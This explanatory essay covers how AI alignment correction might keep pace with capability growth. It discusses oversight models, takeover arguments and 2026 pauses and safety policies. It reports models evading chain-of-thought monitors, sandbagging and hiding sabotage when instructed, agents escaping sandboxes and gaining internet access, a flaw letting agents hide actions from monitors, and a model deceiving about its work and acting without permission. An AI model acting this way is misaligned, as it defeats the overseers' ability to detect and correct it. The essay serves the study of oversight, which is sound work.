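OpenAI found evidence of this problem in September 2026. Many current models work through a task in writing before they answer, and people and other AI systems can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, which describes OpenAI's safety tests, calls the decline "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

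When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it concealed secret messages in ordinary text. Most of the evidence comes from tests that gave Astra this instruction, so it does not show that the model evades monitors unprompted.

Astra did better than Sol on other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It was also better at staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned.

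The two trends make each other harder to interpret. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of the next model's, half as many flags would mean that both models misbehave equally often. There is no evidence that detection fell this far, and a monitor can catch many harmful actions without reading the model's reasoning. But developers need to know how the detection rate changed before they can treat fewer flags as evidence of less misbehaviour. In Sori's equation, a decline in monitorability would lower γ, the share of mistakes that feedback reveals, and the developer would need more correction to compensate.

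Competition could make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its computation without writing it out as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several experts worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would preserve part of the correction process that AI progress might otherwise remove.

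### What the risk ratings measure

Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at low. Both cards refer to an assessment from August, so the change came before Opus 5.5.

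The rating stayed at low for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it but thinks Anthropic's judgements about small changes between models ultimately rest on "vibes". His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the methodology of the August assessment but affirmed that the risk is low.

These ratings are poor evidence about coupling in either direction. They combine how likely a model is to misbehave with how much harm it could do and how well safeguards would contain it. A better-aligned model could therefore receive a worse rating because it is more capable, or because its developer has learned how little it knew about earlier models. Three successive releases might also all be rated "low" despite a steady change within that category.

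Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes several kinds of evidence that Bowkis and colleagues would want people to check for shared errors. One of its arguments relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and one section covers Claude's own review of the assessment. The report also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. If that happened, experience with earlier models would become a less reliable guide at the time developers most needed it.

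### What would count as measured coupling

A direct measurement would follow several generations of models and ask how much deviation AI-assisted correction removes for each unit of capability gained. For each generation, this is

correction per unit of growth = ln(deviation before / deviation after) / ln(new capability / old capability)

The top of the fraction compares deviation immediately before and after correction. Closing 65 per cent of a gap, as Sonnet 5 did, leaves 35 per cent and makes the top of the fraction 1.05. If a developer could do this once for every 2.7-fold rise in capability, correction would be 1.05 per unit of growth. In the minimal model's example with μ = 1, that would be just enough to keep deviation bounded, but less than the 1.33 needed to keep it below 0.3 at every growth rate. The range of 26 to 96 per cent for the ten separate failures corresponds to 0.3 to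 3.2, so correction could be too weak to contain one of them even if the average were high enough.

These conversions only illustrate the calculation. Nobody has measured μ for the same failures, and the ten-failure results come from a strong model correcting much weaker ones. One successful round is also weak evidence that the next will succeed. The following table shows an invented series of models, each 2.7 times as capable as the last.

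| Correction of | Deviation removed | Correction per unit of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 75% | 1.39 |
| Third model | 70% | 1.20 |
| Fourth model | 60% | 0.92 |

Each of the three rounds removes more than half of the deviation, so a developer might report each one as a success. But if μ is 1, correction is weaker than amplification by the fourth model. A rising alignment burden could produce this pattern if the effort spent on correction stayed the same.

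The last column also includes correction by people working in calendar time. To isolate κ, researchers would have to hold human work per year constant and compare periods of faster and slower growth. They would also need to measure capability on the same scale throughout and test each model again after further training. They should plant some of the test failures themselves and hide them from the automated correctors, so that they can count how many the correctors miss.

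Existing safety tests don't yet provide such a series, because the tests change between releases and their results often move in different directions. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 handled multi-turn conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about tracking and surveillance worse. A practical start would be to repeat the Sonnet 5 experiment with each new pair of models, under the same limits on time and computing power.

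## Tipping points and failures that cannot be undone

The minimal model assumes that correction is equally strong at any level of deviation. This assumption becomes doubtful once AI systems do much of the correcting. A system that has drifted far may do worse alignment work, hide faults or resist changes, so correction may weaken when developers need more of it. Deviation can then have a tipping point, and a short burst of growth can do lasting harm even if the long-run condition for safety doesn't depend on the growth rate.

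The following equation illustrates this with invented numbers. Per unit of capability growth, deviation changes by

de/dx = 0.1 − 0.5e(1 − e)

The 0.1 is new drift, and the rest is correction. Correction rises with e at first because there is more to correct, but the factor 1 − e reduces it because a more deviant system helps less. Correction is strongest at a deviation of 0.5 and falls to zero at 1. Beyond 1, the system adds to the deviation. Drift and correction balance at deviations of 0.28 and 0.72. Deviation settles near 0.28 if it starts below 0.72, but grows without limit if it starts above 0.72.

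Steady growth at any speed is safe here if deviation starts low enough. But suppose a new kind of system makes the developers' tests useless, and they need six months to build new ones. Without correction during those months, deviation rises by 0.1 for each unit of growth. If capability doubles every four months, deviation rises from 0.28 to about 0.38, then falls once the new tests are ready. If capability doubles every 25 days (g = 10), deviation reaches 0.78 and keeps rising after correction resumes. After a six-month lapse, deviation falls back only if the growth rate is below about 8.9, or a doubling every four weeks.

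Slowing growth after the crossing delays deviation reaching 1 but does not prevent it. Starting from 0.78, deviation reaches 1 in seven months if growth stays at g = 10 and in about 11 years if growth slows to g = 0.5. Stopping growth altogether would hold deviation at 0.78.

This result assumes that all correction needs the system's cooperation. Suppose outside auditors also remove deviation at a rate of 0.1 per year, whatever the system does. At g = 10, deviation that starts at 0.78 still runs away. But if developers slow growth to below about 5.9 right after the burst, deviation starts to fall, and at g = 0.5 it settles at 0.16. A slowdown can therefore work if there is even weak correction that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation.

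### When oversight itself breaks down

In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) place the tipping point in oversight rather than in the AI system. They model a "gate", a check that can refuse to let a system act. Capability and control have separate bifurcations, which are changes in the number or stability of the states in which a system can settle. Neither bifurcation implies the other, so a more capable system isn't automatically easier to control.

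The demand for control depends on how many kinds of behaviour the overseers have to tell apart. Li and Lu measure it in bits:

V_a = log₂(1 + MS)

M is the scope, or the size of the set of tasks the system might do. S is capability, defined as the share of that set the system covers, from 0 to 1. Because S can't exceed 1, demand can't exceed log₂(1 + M). With a scope of 1,023, overseers could never need more than 10 bits.

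V_c is what the overseers can actually distinguish, also in bits. If failure sets in abruptly, Li and Lu's equation for the gap between V_c and V_a is equivalent to

dV_c/dt = ρu − (μ + γ)V_c

Here u is investment in oversight and ρ is how productive that investment is. The constant μ, which stood for amplification in the minimal model, is now the rate at which oversight decays as staff leave, standards shift and new models replace old ones. The erosion rate, γ, is zero while oversight meets demand and becomes positive when oversight falls short, because the overseers then start to lose their effectiveness.

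In the long run, capability approaches its maximum and demand stops rising. Healthy oversight can then meet demand if

μ log₂(1 + M) / (ρu) < 1

The growth rate does not appear in this condition, but it affects whether oversight is still healthy by the time the long run arrives.

Suppose demand can reach 10 bits, investment adds 6 bits a year, and the decay rate μ is 0.5 per year. The ratio is 0.83, so the condition holds, and healthy oversight settles at 12 bits. If erosion adds 0.5 to the decay rate, failing oversight settles at only 6. Now suppose oversight starts at 4 bits and demand rises steadily from 3 to 10. If the rise takes five years, oversight stays ahead. If it takes one year, demand overtakes oversight within four months, and oversight never gets above 6 bits. Oversight stays ahead only if the rise takes longer than about 2.8 years.

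Li and Lu conclude that a single crossing can be permanent even when the long-run condition holds, a dependence on the past that mathematicians call hysteresis. In the example, the developer must invest more than 5 bits a year to keep control but more than 10 to regain it, so investing 6 would not restore control once it is lost. Li and Lu's statement that oversight "must hold in the long run" under their condition is too strong, because their classification of outcomes allows both healthy and failed oversight at these values. Recovery is certain only if the ratio stays below 1 when μ + γ replaces μ, and in the example that ratio is 1.67.

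The failure is also permanent only as long as nothing else changes. Slowing growth wouldn't help, because demand has already reached 10 bits. But the developer could double its investment, or cut the system's scope from 1,023 to below about 60, which would bring demand under 6 bits. Oversight would then recover, and the developer could later widen the scope again. Cutting the scope is possible only if the developer can still restrict what the system does.

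There may also be no tipping point. Li and Lu show that one exists only if erosion exceeds about 4μw, where w is the width of the transition from healthy to failing oversight, measured as a share of demand. If μ is 0.5 and w is 0.1, erosion has to exceed roughly 0.2 per year. With weaker erosion, oversight declines smoothly when demand rises and recovers when demand falls.

### What the model assumes about demand

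The growth rate drops out of the long-run condition only because Li and Lu define capability as a share of a fixed set of tasks, which keeps demand bounded. They don't measure any real system approaching such a limit. If people keep finding new uses for AI, the scope grows too, and each doubling of the scope adds about one bit of demand. In the example, two more doublings would raise demand to the 12 bits that healthy oversight can provide, whether they took two months or two years. Unless investment or its productivity also rose, the speed of growth would then determine only when control failed.

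The same bound supports Li and Lu's claim that the cost of oversight has a ceiling that depends on scope, not capability. But the evidence they cite suggests that costs rise faster than they assume. Measured audit costs follow a power law, as Canale assumes for the alignment burden, and none of the studies Li and Lu cite finds logarithmic growth. If costs grew as the square root of scope, going from a thousand tasks to a million would multiply them by 32, while under Li and Lu's formula they would only double. Hysteresis comes from the erosion term and doesn't require bounded demand.

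The evidence for erosion is thin. Li and Lu cite research in which training a model on a narrow task made it misbehave more broadly, but this doesn't show that overseers become less effective.

Li and Lu have better data on how much people miss. In two randomised trials of journal peer review, a single reviewer found 21 to 30 per cent of the errors. At that rate, they calculate, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss at most 5 per cent. They then checked 60 accepted code changes from each of four large open-source projects and found an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change. They estimate that the ratio that should stay below 1 is between 4.5 and 9.8 in these projects.

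Those figures could count against the theory. Li and Lu say that stable oversight at a ratio above 1 would refute their classification. If review in these long-running projects has been stable, either the classification is wrong or the estimate leaves out other safeguards, such as automated tests. Li and Lu acknowledge that nobody has verified any of their claims on a real system, and that the model's parameters still need data from real organisations.

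They also treat ρ, the productivity of oversight, as constant. They note that if AI auditing made ρ rise with capability, oversight might keep pace indefinitely. This is the coupling claim, which their model leaves open.

Li and Lu insist that the gate must be independent of the system it controls. In their view, teaching a system human preferences, or making it corrigible, makes it more likely to obey the gate but doesn't make the gate independent. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose safety interlock failed after its makers moved it into the machine's own software. Christiano's corrigible systems, by contrast, would help repair themselves. The two approaches can work together, since the outside auditors in the first example are useful when the system no longer helps with its own repair.

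### Only one critical try

The most familiar argument about irreversible failure in AI is that people will get only one "first critical try". Yudkowsky made it in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, and restated it in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He argues that people can test weak systems safely, but at some point they will run one that could kill them or take away their power to stop it. If that system is misaligned, they can't try again.

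Yudkowsky's main analogy is with space probes. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so they could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact with the lander because the fault had disabled the radio link needed to repair it.

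Tests beforehand may also miss the conditions that matter. The Mars Observer probe fell silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. What engineers had learned from earlier probes and tests on Earth was not enough to prevent this. In control theory terms, one commenter wrote, Viking 1 lost its only channel for correction, while nobody detected Mars Observer's drift until it was too late.

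Carlsmith tries to make the argument more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties the first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. This threshold depends on how powerful the systems are, not how misaligned they are, so crossing it with well-aligned systems need not be a disaster, and badly misaligned systems below it may still be correctable.

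The main reply is that many weaker systems come first. Carlsmith writes that people can catch these systems attempting to take over and learn from the attempt. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, because they have practised in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. Readers commenting under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay quoted Christiano, who expects to learn a lot from trial and error, and the alignment researcher Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

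Another commenter argued that weaker systems could help with alignment whether misalignment appears early or late. If it appears early, researchers can study it while the systems are still weak. If it appears late, researchers can use capable systems that aren't yet misaligned to do much of the alignment work.

Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn from weaker systems. His defenders pointed out in the same discussion that he questions whether they will learn enough. *AGI Ruin* gives an example from the history of neural networks. Most networks used sigmoid functions, which transmit training signals poorly through many layers, for decades before researchers discovered and adopted a much simpler function that works far better. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first critical try with the equivalent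 of sigmoids. He does not claim that the problem would be impossible for ordinary human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

How much people can learn depends partly on how fast capability grows. Suppose a type of fault first becomes visible at some level of capability, systems become able to block correction at 16 times that level, and each correction takes six months. If capability doubles every four months, developers have 16 months, enough to complete two corrections and start a third. If it doubles every month, they have four months, too little for even one. Even the slower pace leaves too little time if systems become able to block correction at only twice the level where the fault appears. Nobody knows how far apart the two levels are, or whether a fix that works at the first would still work at the second.

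Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early AGI systems make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them change course if a model turns out to be misaligned. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Such safeguards lower the standard that each new model has to meet, as long as they still work on a misaligned one. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that Viking 1 also had a way to correct mistakes and was still lost.

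Passing the first critical try may not be enough, because later systems bring new critical tries. One commenter noted that if the risks are independent, they have to shrink faster than 1/n, where n counts the tries, to keep the chance of surviving them all from approaching zero. If the first try carries a 10 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving every try is about 81 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent divided by n, the chance of survival falls below half after about 530 tries and approaches zero as the tries continue. As with handovers from one overseer to the next, speed matters only if it changes the risk of each try.

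### Catastrophe without a fast takeoff

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that serious risk doesn't require a fast takeoff, a sudden jump, an intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement or a single dominant system. Many misaligned systems of similar ability could together leave people without power. In a slow takeoff, the question is whether people respond well enough to the failures they see.

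Carlsmith calls the early failures "warning shots". Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when they will get caught, so people will probably see some of them lie, break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this description. Such incidents can set off wider corrections, including product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

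But Carlsmith gives three reasons not to rely on warning shots. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only what they can see. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting what people will detect, so warning shots may become rarer even if alignment hasn't improved. Third, some developers will go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is low or the rewards are worth it. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

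The equation at the start of this section also allows for slow failure. Suppose each unit of growth adds more drift than the last, perhaps because developers give their systems longer tasks with less supervision.

| New drift per unit of growth | Deviation settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| above 0.125 | never settles | none |

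As new drift increases, the level at which deviation settles and the tipping point move towards each other, so smaller and smaller shocks can cause a runaway. When new drift exceeds 0.125, both disappear, and deviation runs away at any growth rate. Just above 0.125, deviation rises so slowly that a developer could easily mistake the system for a stable one at first. With new drift of 0.13, deviation takes 46 units of growth to rise from 0.28 to 0.72, compared with about five units when new drift is 0.2. Li and Lu find the same pattern in their model, where oversight collapses more slowly the closer it is to the threshold.

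Carlsmith still thinks speed matters, because rapid progress leaves less time for correction and turns a lead of a few months into a larger advantage. But he describes failures that could continue in a gradual takeoff. If aligned systems cost more or perform worse, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. A misaligned system with long-term aims may also behave well for years after its release, until other failures have disrupted society enough to make seizing power worth the risk. Extra time would help with that system only if people used that time to find faults that had not yet shown up in its behaviour.

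He considered a world in which developers have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He gave a 65 per cent chance that misaligned systems in that world would seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. If they did, he gave a 40 per cent chance that the failures would grow until almost all of humanity had permanently lost power, so he thought correction would more likely than not contain even failures on that scale. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, but called that estimate highly unstable and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

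## Speed limits and correction requirements in policy

The ceiling claim supports speed limits, while the coupling claim supports correction requirements. A speed limit holds down the growth rate g, for example by capping computing power, capability gains per month or the amount of AI research that AI systems do. A correction requirement lets developers go on to more capable systems only after they pass stated tests, without setting a rate. A pause can serve either purpose, depending on what people do during it.

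### Limiting speed

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the basic case for slowing down in an essay on "capability restraint". He argues that safety work takes time at every stage of development, so the number of months available matters even if AI systems do most of the work. He thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", which means making it possible to slow down later if the evidence justifies it.

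Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes an explicit speed limit on software progress, which comes from better algorithms and data rather than more chips. Suppose the computing power a company needs for a given result used to halve every year. If AI tripled that pace, it would halve every four months, and g would rise from 0.69 to 2.08. The note treats AI that could triple the pace as very dangerous. It proposes that companies pause once AI has doubled the pace, measured as three years of progress in 18 months, unless they already have strong protections. These include security against theft by states and an outside body that approves major decisions. Companies would also work out how fast they can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

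In this scheme, the pause starts when progress reaches the speed limit and ends when correction improves. The note ranks the speed limit below security, alignment and outside oversight. METR estimates that AI speeds up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, which is already close to the trigger, although software progress may not speed up as much as research.

Computing power is easier to limit than software. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments can try to control. But algorithms can still improve under a cap on chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, effective computing power still grows at a g of 1.1 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, or 2.3 at the higher estimate of tenfold a year. The cap would probably slow algorithmic research too, since experiments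 need chips, but perhaps not by much. In modeling takeoff, Gan assumes that cutting research computing power to a quarter only halves the pace of research.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would limit particular activities instead. They want the US government to work out which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If AI crosses those thresholds, the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety research, defences against misuse, and spreading existing AI through the economy.

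The use of those resources matters a great deal, because a speed limit does not help if correction does not improve in the meantime. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance falls to 71 per cent when the freed computing power goes to customers and to 29 per cent when it goes to safety research. The starting risk and the premise that safety research steadily reduces danger are both assumptions, so the comparison shows how much the use of a pause could matter but does not estimate how much risk a real pause would remove.

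### Requiring correction

Correction requirements were already part of company policy before 2026. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the early policies set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were not good enough for the risks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends further requirements for automated research, including that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over that work. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed a much stricter rule. Its open letter, described in *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably.

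A developer can present its evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea from deployment to training. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

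卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety rules for training runs. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Someone other than the main author writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. These rules test for deviation and also shorten the correction delay, because a run cannot continue past the deadline for responding to an alert.

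But a test is only as useful as its ability to detect deviation. Suppose a fifth of new models are unacceptable, and a test passes every acceptable one. If it catches 80 per cent of the unacceptable ones, about 5 per cent of the models that pass are still unacceptable. If it catches only 40 per cent, that share rises to about 13 per cent. Repeated attempts make this worse, because an unacceptable model with a 20 per cent chance of passing each time has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. A developer that adjusts a failed model until it passes may therefore have fixed the problem, or may only have found a version that the test fails to catch.

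### What companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened the correction requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that version 3.0 dropped the promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a count of 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories want "the option to buy time"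 for security measures and stronger oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

OpenAI made both claims that summer. It made the ceiling claim in its endorsement of the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, where it predicted that AI progress may one day accelerate so much that the world has to pace it. It made the coupling claim in August, when it wrote that it expected AI models to do most security work soon, which would let its safeguards "scale with model capability".

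By then the July attack on Hugging Face had led OpenAI to pause some of its work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

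Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to make the same commitment.

On 20 September, OpenAI paused again, halting the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security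 overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. OpenAI compared two successive models, found that deviation had risen, and withheld the newer one. But the company hopes to train the same base model further, so the decision limits this release more than the growth of capability. Further training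 would also show whether the deception can be removed this way or only becomes harder to find.

| Measure in 2026 | Class |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Removes a test of correction |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Prepares for a limit on speed |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer | Test of correction |
| Anthropic's halt of riskier training, summer | Test of correction |
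| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Both |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | Test of correction |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, September | Test of correction |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Test of correction |
| Anthropic's postponement of its next training run, autumn | Both |

OpenAI's two pauses had little effect on the speed of growth, so they count as tests of correction, and their value lies in the repairs. If capability doubles every four months, a complete halt of two weeks gives up about 8 per cent growth, and one of 11 days about 6 per cent. Anthropic's postponement from November to January was long enough to affect speed, and it also helped correction by moving staff to safeguards. None of the measures set a maximum growth rate, and OpenAI decided for itself in both pauses when the repairs were good enough.

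OpenAI has since moved further towards tests that would also bind other developers. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company accepts that such requirements slow its releases. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that on or before 1 December the company proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or what would count as passing.

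### When a rival keeps going

A company or country that holds back alone may only change who builds the dangerous system. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by adopting the leader's methods. The second source accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at first but disappears as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which gives the leader time for a limited pause.

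Some domestic rules, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, backfire in this model. Under the ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep its estimated danger below a set level. This reduces the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems, considered alone, from 75 to 65 per cent. But with the follower racing, the global chance rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up. If the leader instead raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power without slowing down, the global chance falls to 57 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 99 per cent under either policy, and even the 12-month pause for safety research lowers it only to 94 per cent.

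A joint pause avoids this problem, but the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up with its paused rival. Both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. However, they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that restarts later has more of it to use. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.7 months two years in.

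Gan combines this with a simple game. Each country receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a secret advance, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With a chance p of being caught, cheating is therefore worth

3.2 − 2.2p

Inspectors need only a 0.32 chance (p) of catching the cheat in time to bring the expected value of cheating down to 2.5, the value of complying. But as that time shrinks, they have to inspect faster, which costs more money.

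| Month of the pause | Months to catch up | Payoff from complying, after inspection costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as those 18.9 months.

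Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart after catching the other, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5. Agreement is harder between near-equal rivals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months from the outset, and no agreement is possible at the basic cost of inspection.

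A cap on computing power could do more alongside a freeze on AI than it does alone. With both countries' AI frozen, only growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time, so a treaty that also froze their stocks of chips would keep that time from getting any shorter.

The dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The model also treats any moment when the follower overtakes the frozen leader as a strategic loss. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability level first after its planned restart. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

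Carlsmith questions another assumption, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does. He thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In his example, a country that rushes ahead alone faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 10 per cent if neither side rushes. Putting those numbers into Gan's formula lowers the payoff of an undetected advance from 3.2 to 1.7, below the 2.5 from complying. Neither country would then need inspectors to make it comply, though each might still want them for reassurance.

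This helps only if governments believe the risk is that high. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that dismisses the danger would rush ahead anyway and might not want an agreement. Fear can also weaken an agreement. If governments believed that racing carried the 80 per cent risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather tolerate a secret advance than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter one. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

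### Limiting access instead

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends restricting what AI systems can do and find out. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, represents a system's impact on the world as

impact = IKC + KC + C

where intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) each run from 0 to 1. Control means the actions a system can take with its current permissions and tools. If I is 1, K is 0.5 and C is 0.1, impact is 0.2. Halving intelligence reduces it to 0.175, while halving control reduces it to 0.1. But control appears in every term because Luuk put it there, so the formula expresses his view more than it supports it.

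His simulations give a more specific reason. A more intelligent AI agent picks better ideas to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that deliberately picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time. In a purely digital setting, the smarter agent was 8.6 times as fast. When ten steps also needed outside authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because both agents had to wait for the same approvals.

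Access limits reduce the harm that a given deviation can do, so people can tolerate more of it, but they don't change g or reduce the deviation itself. In the minimal model with κ = 1.2, increasing the tolerated deviation from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the ceiling on g from 7.5 to 20. This works only if the limits hold, and a capable system may find ways around them, as OpenAI's agents did in the September tests when they escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest in purely digital domains, where tests are fast, and suggests making important actions depend on physical steps. He also assumes that testing time is fixed, but a more intelligent agent might design quicker tests.

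### The case against slowing down

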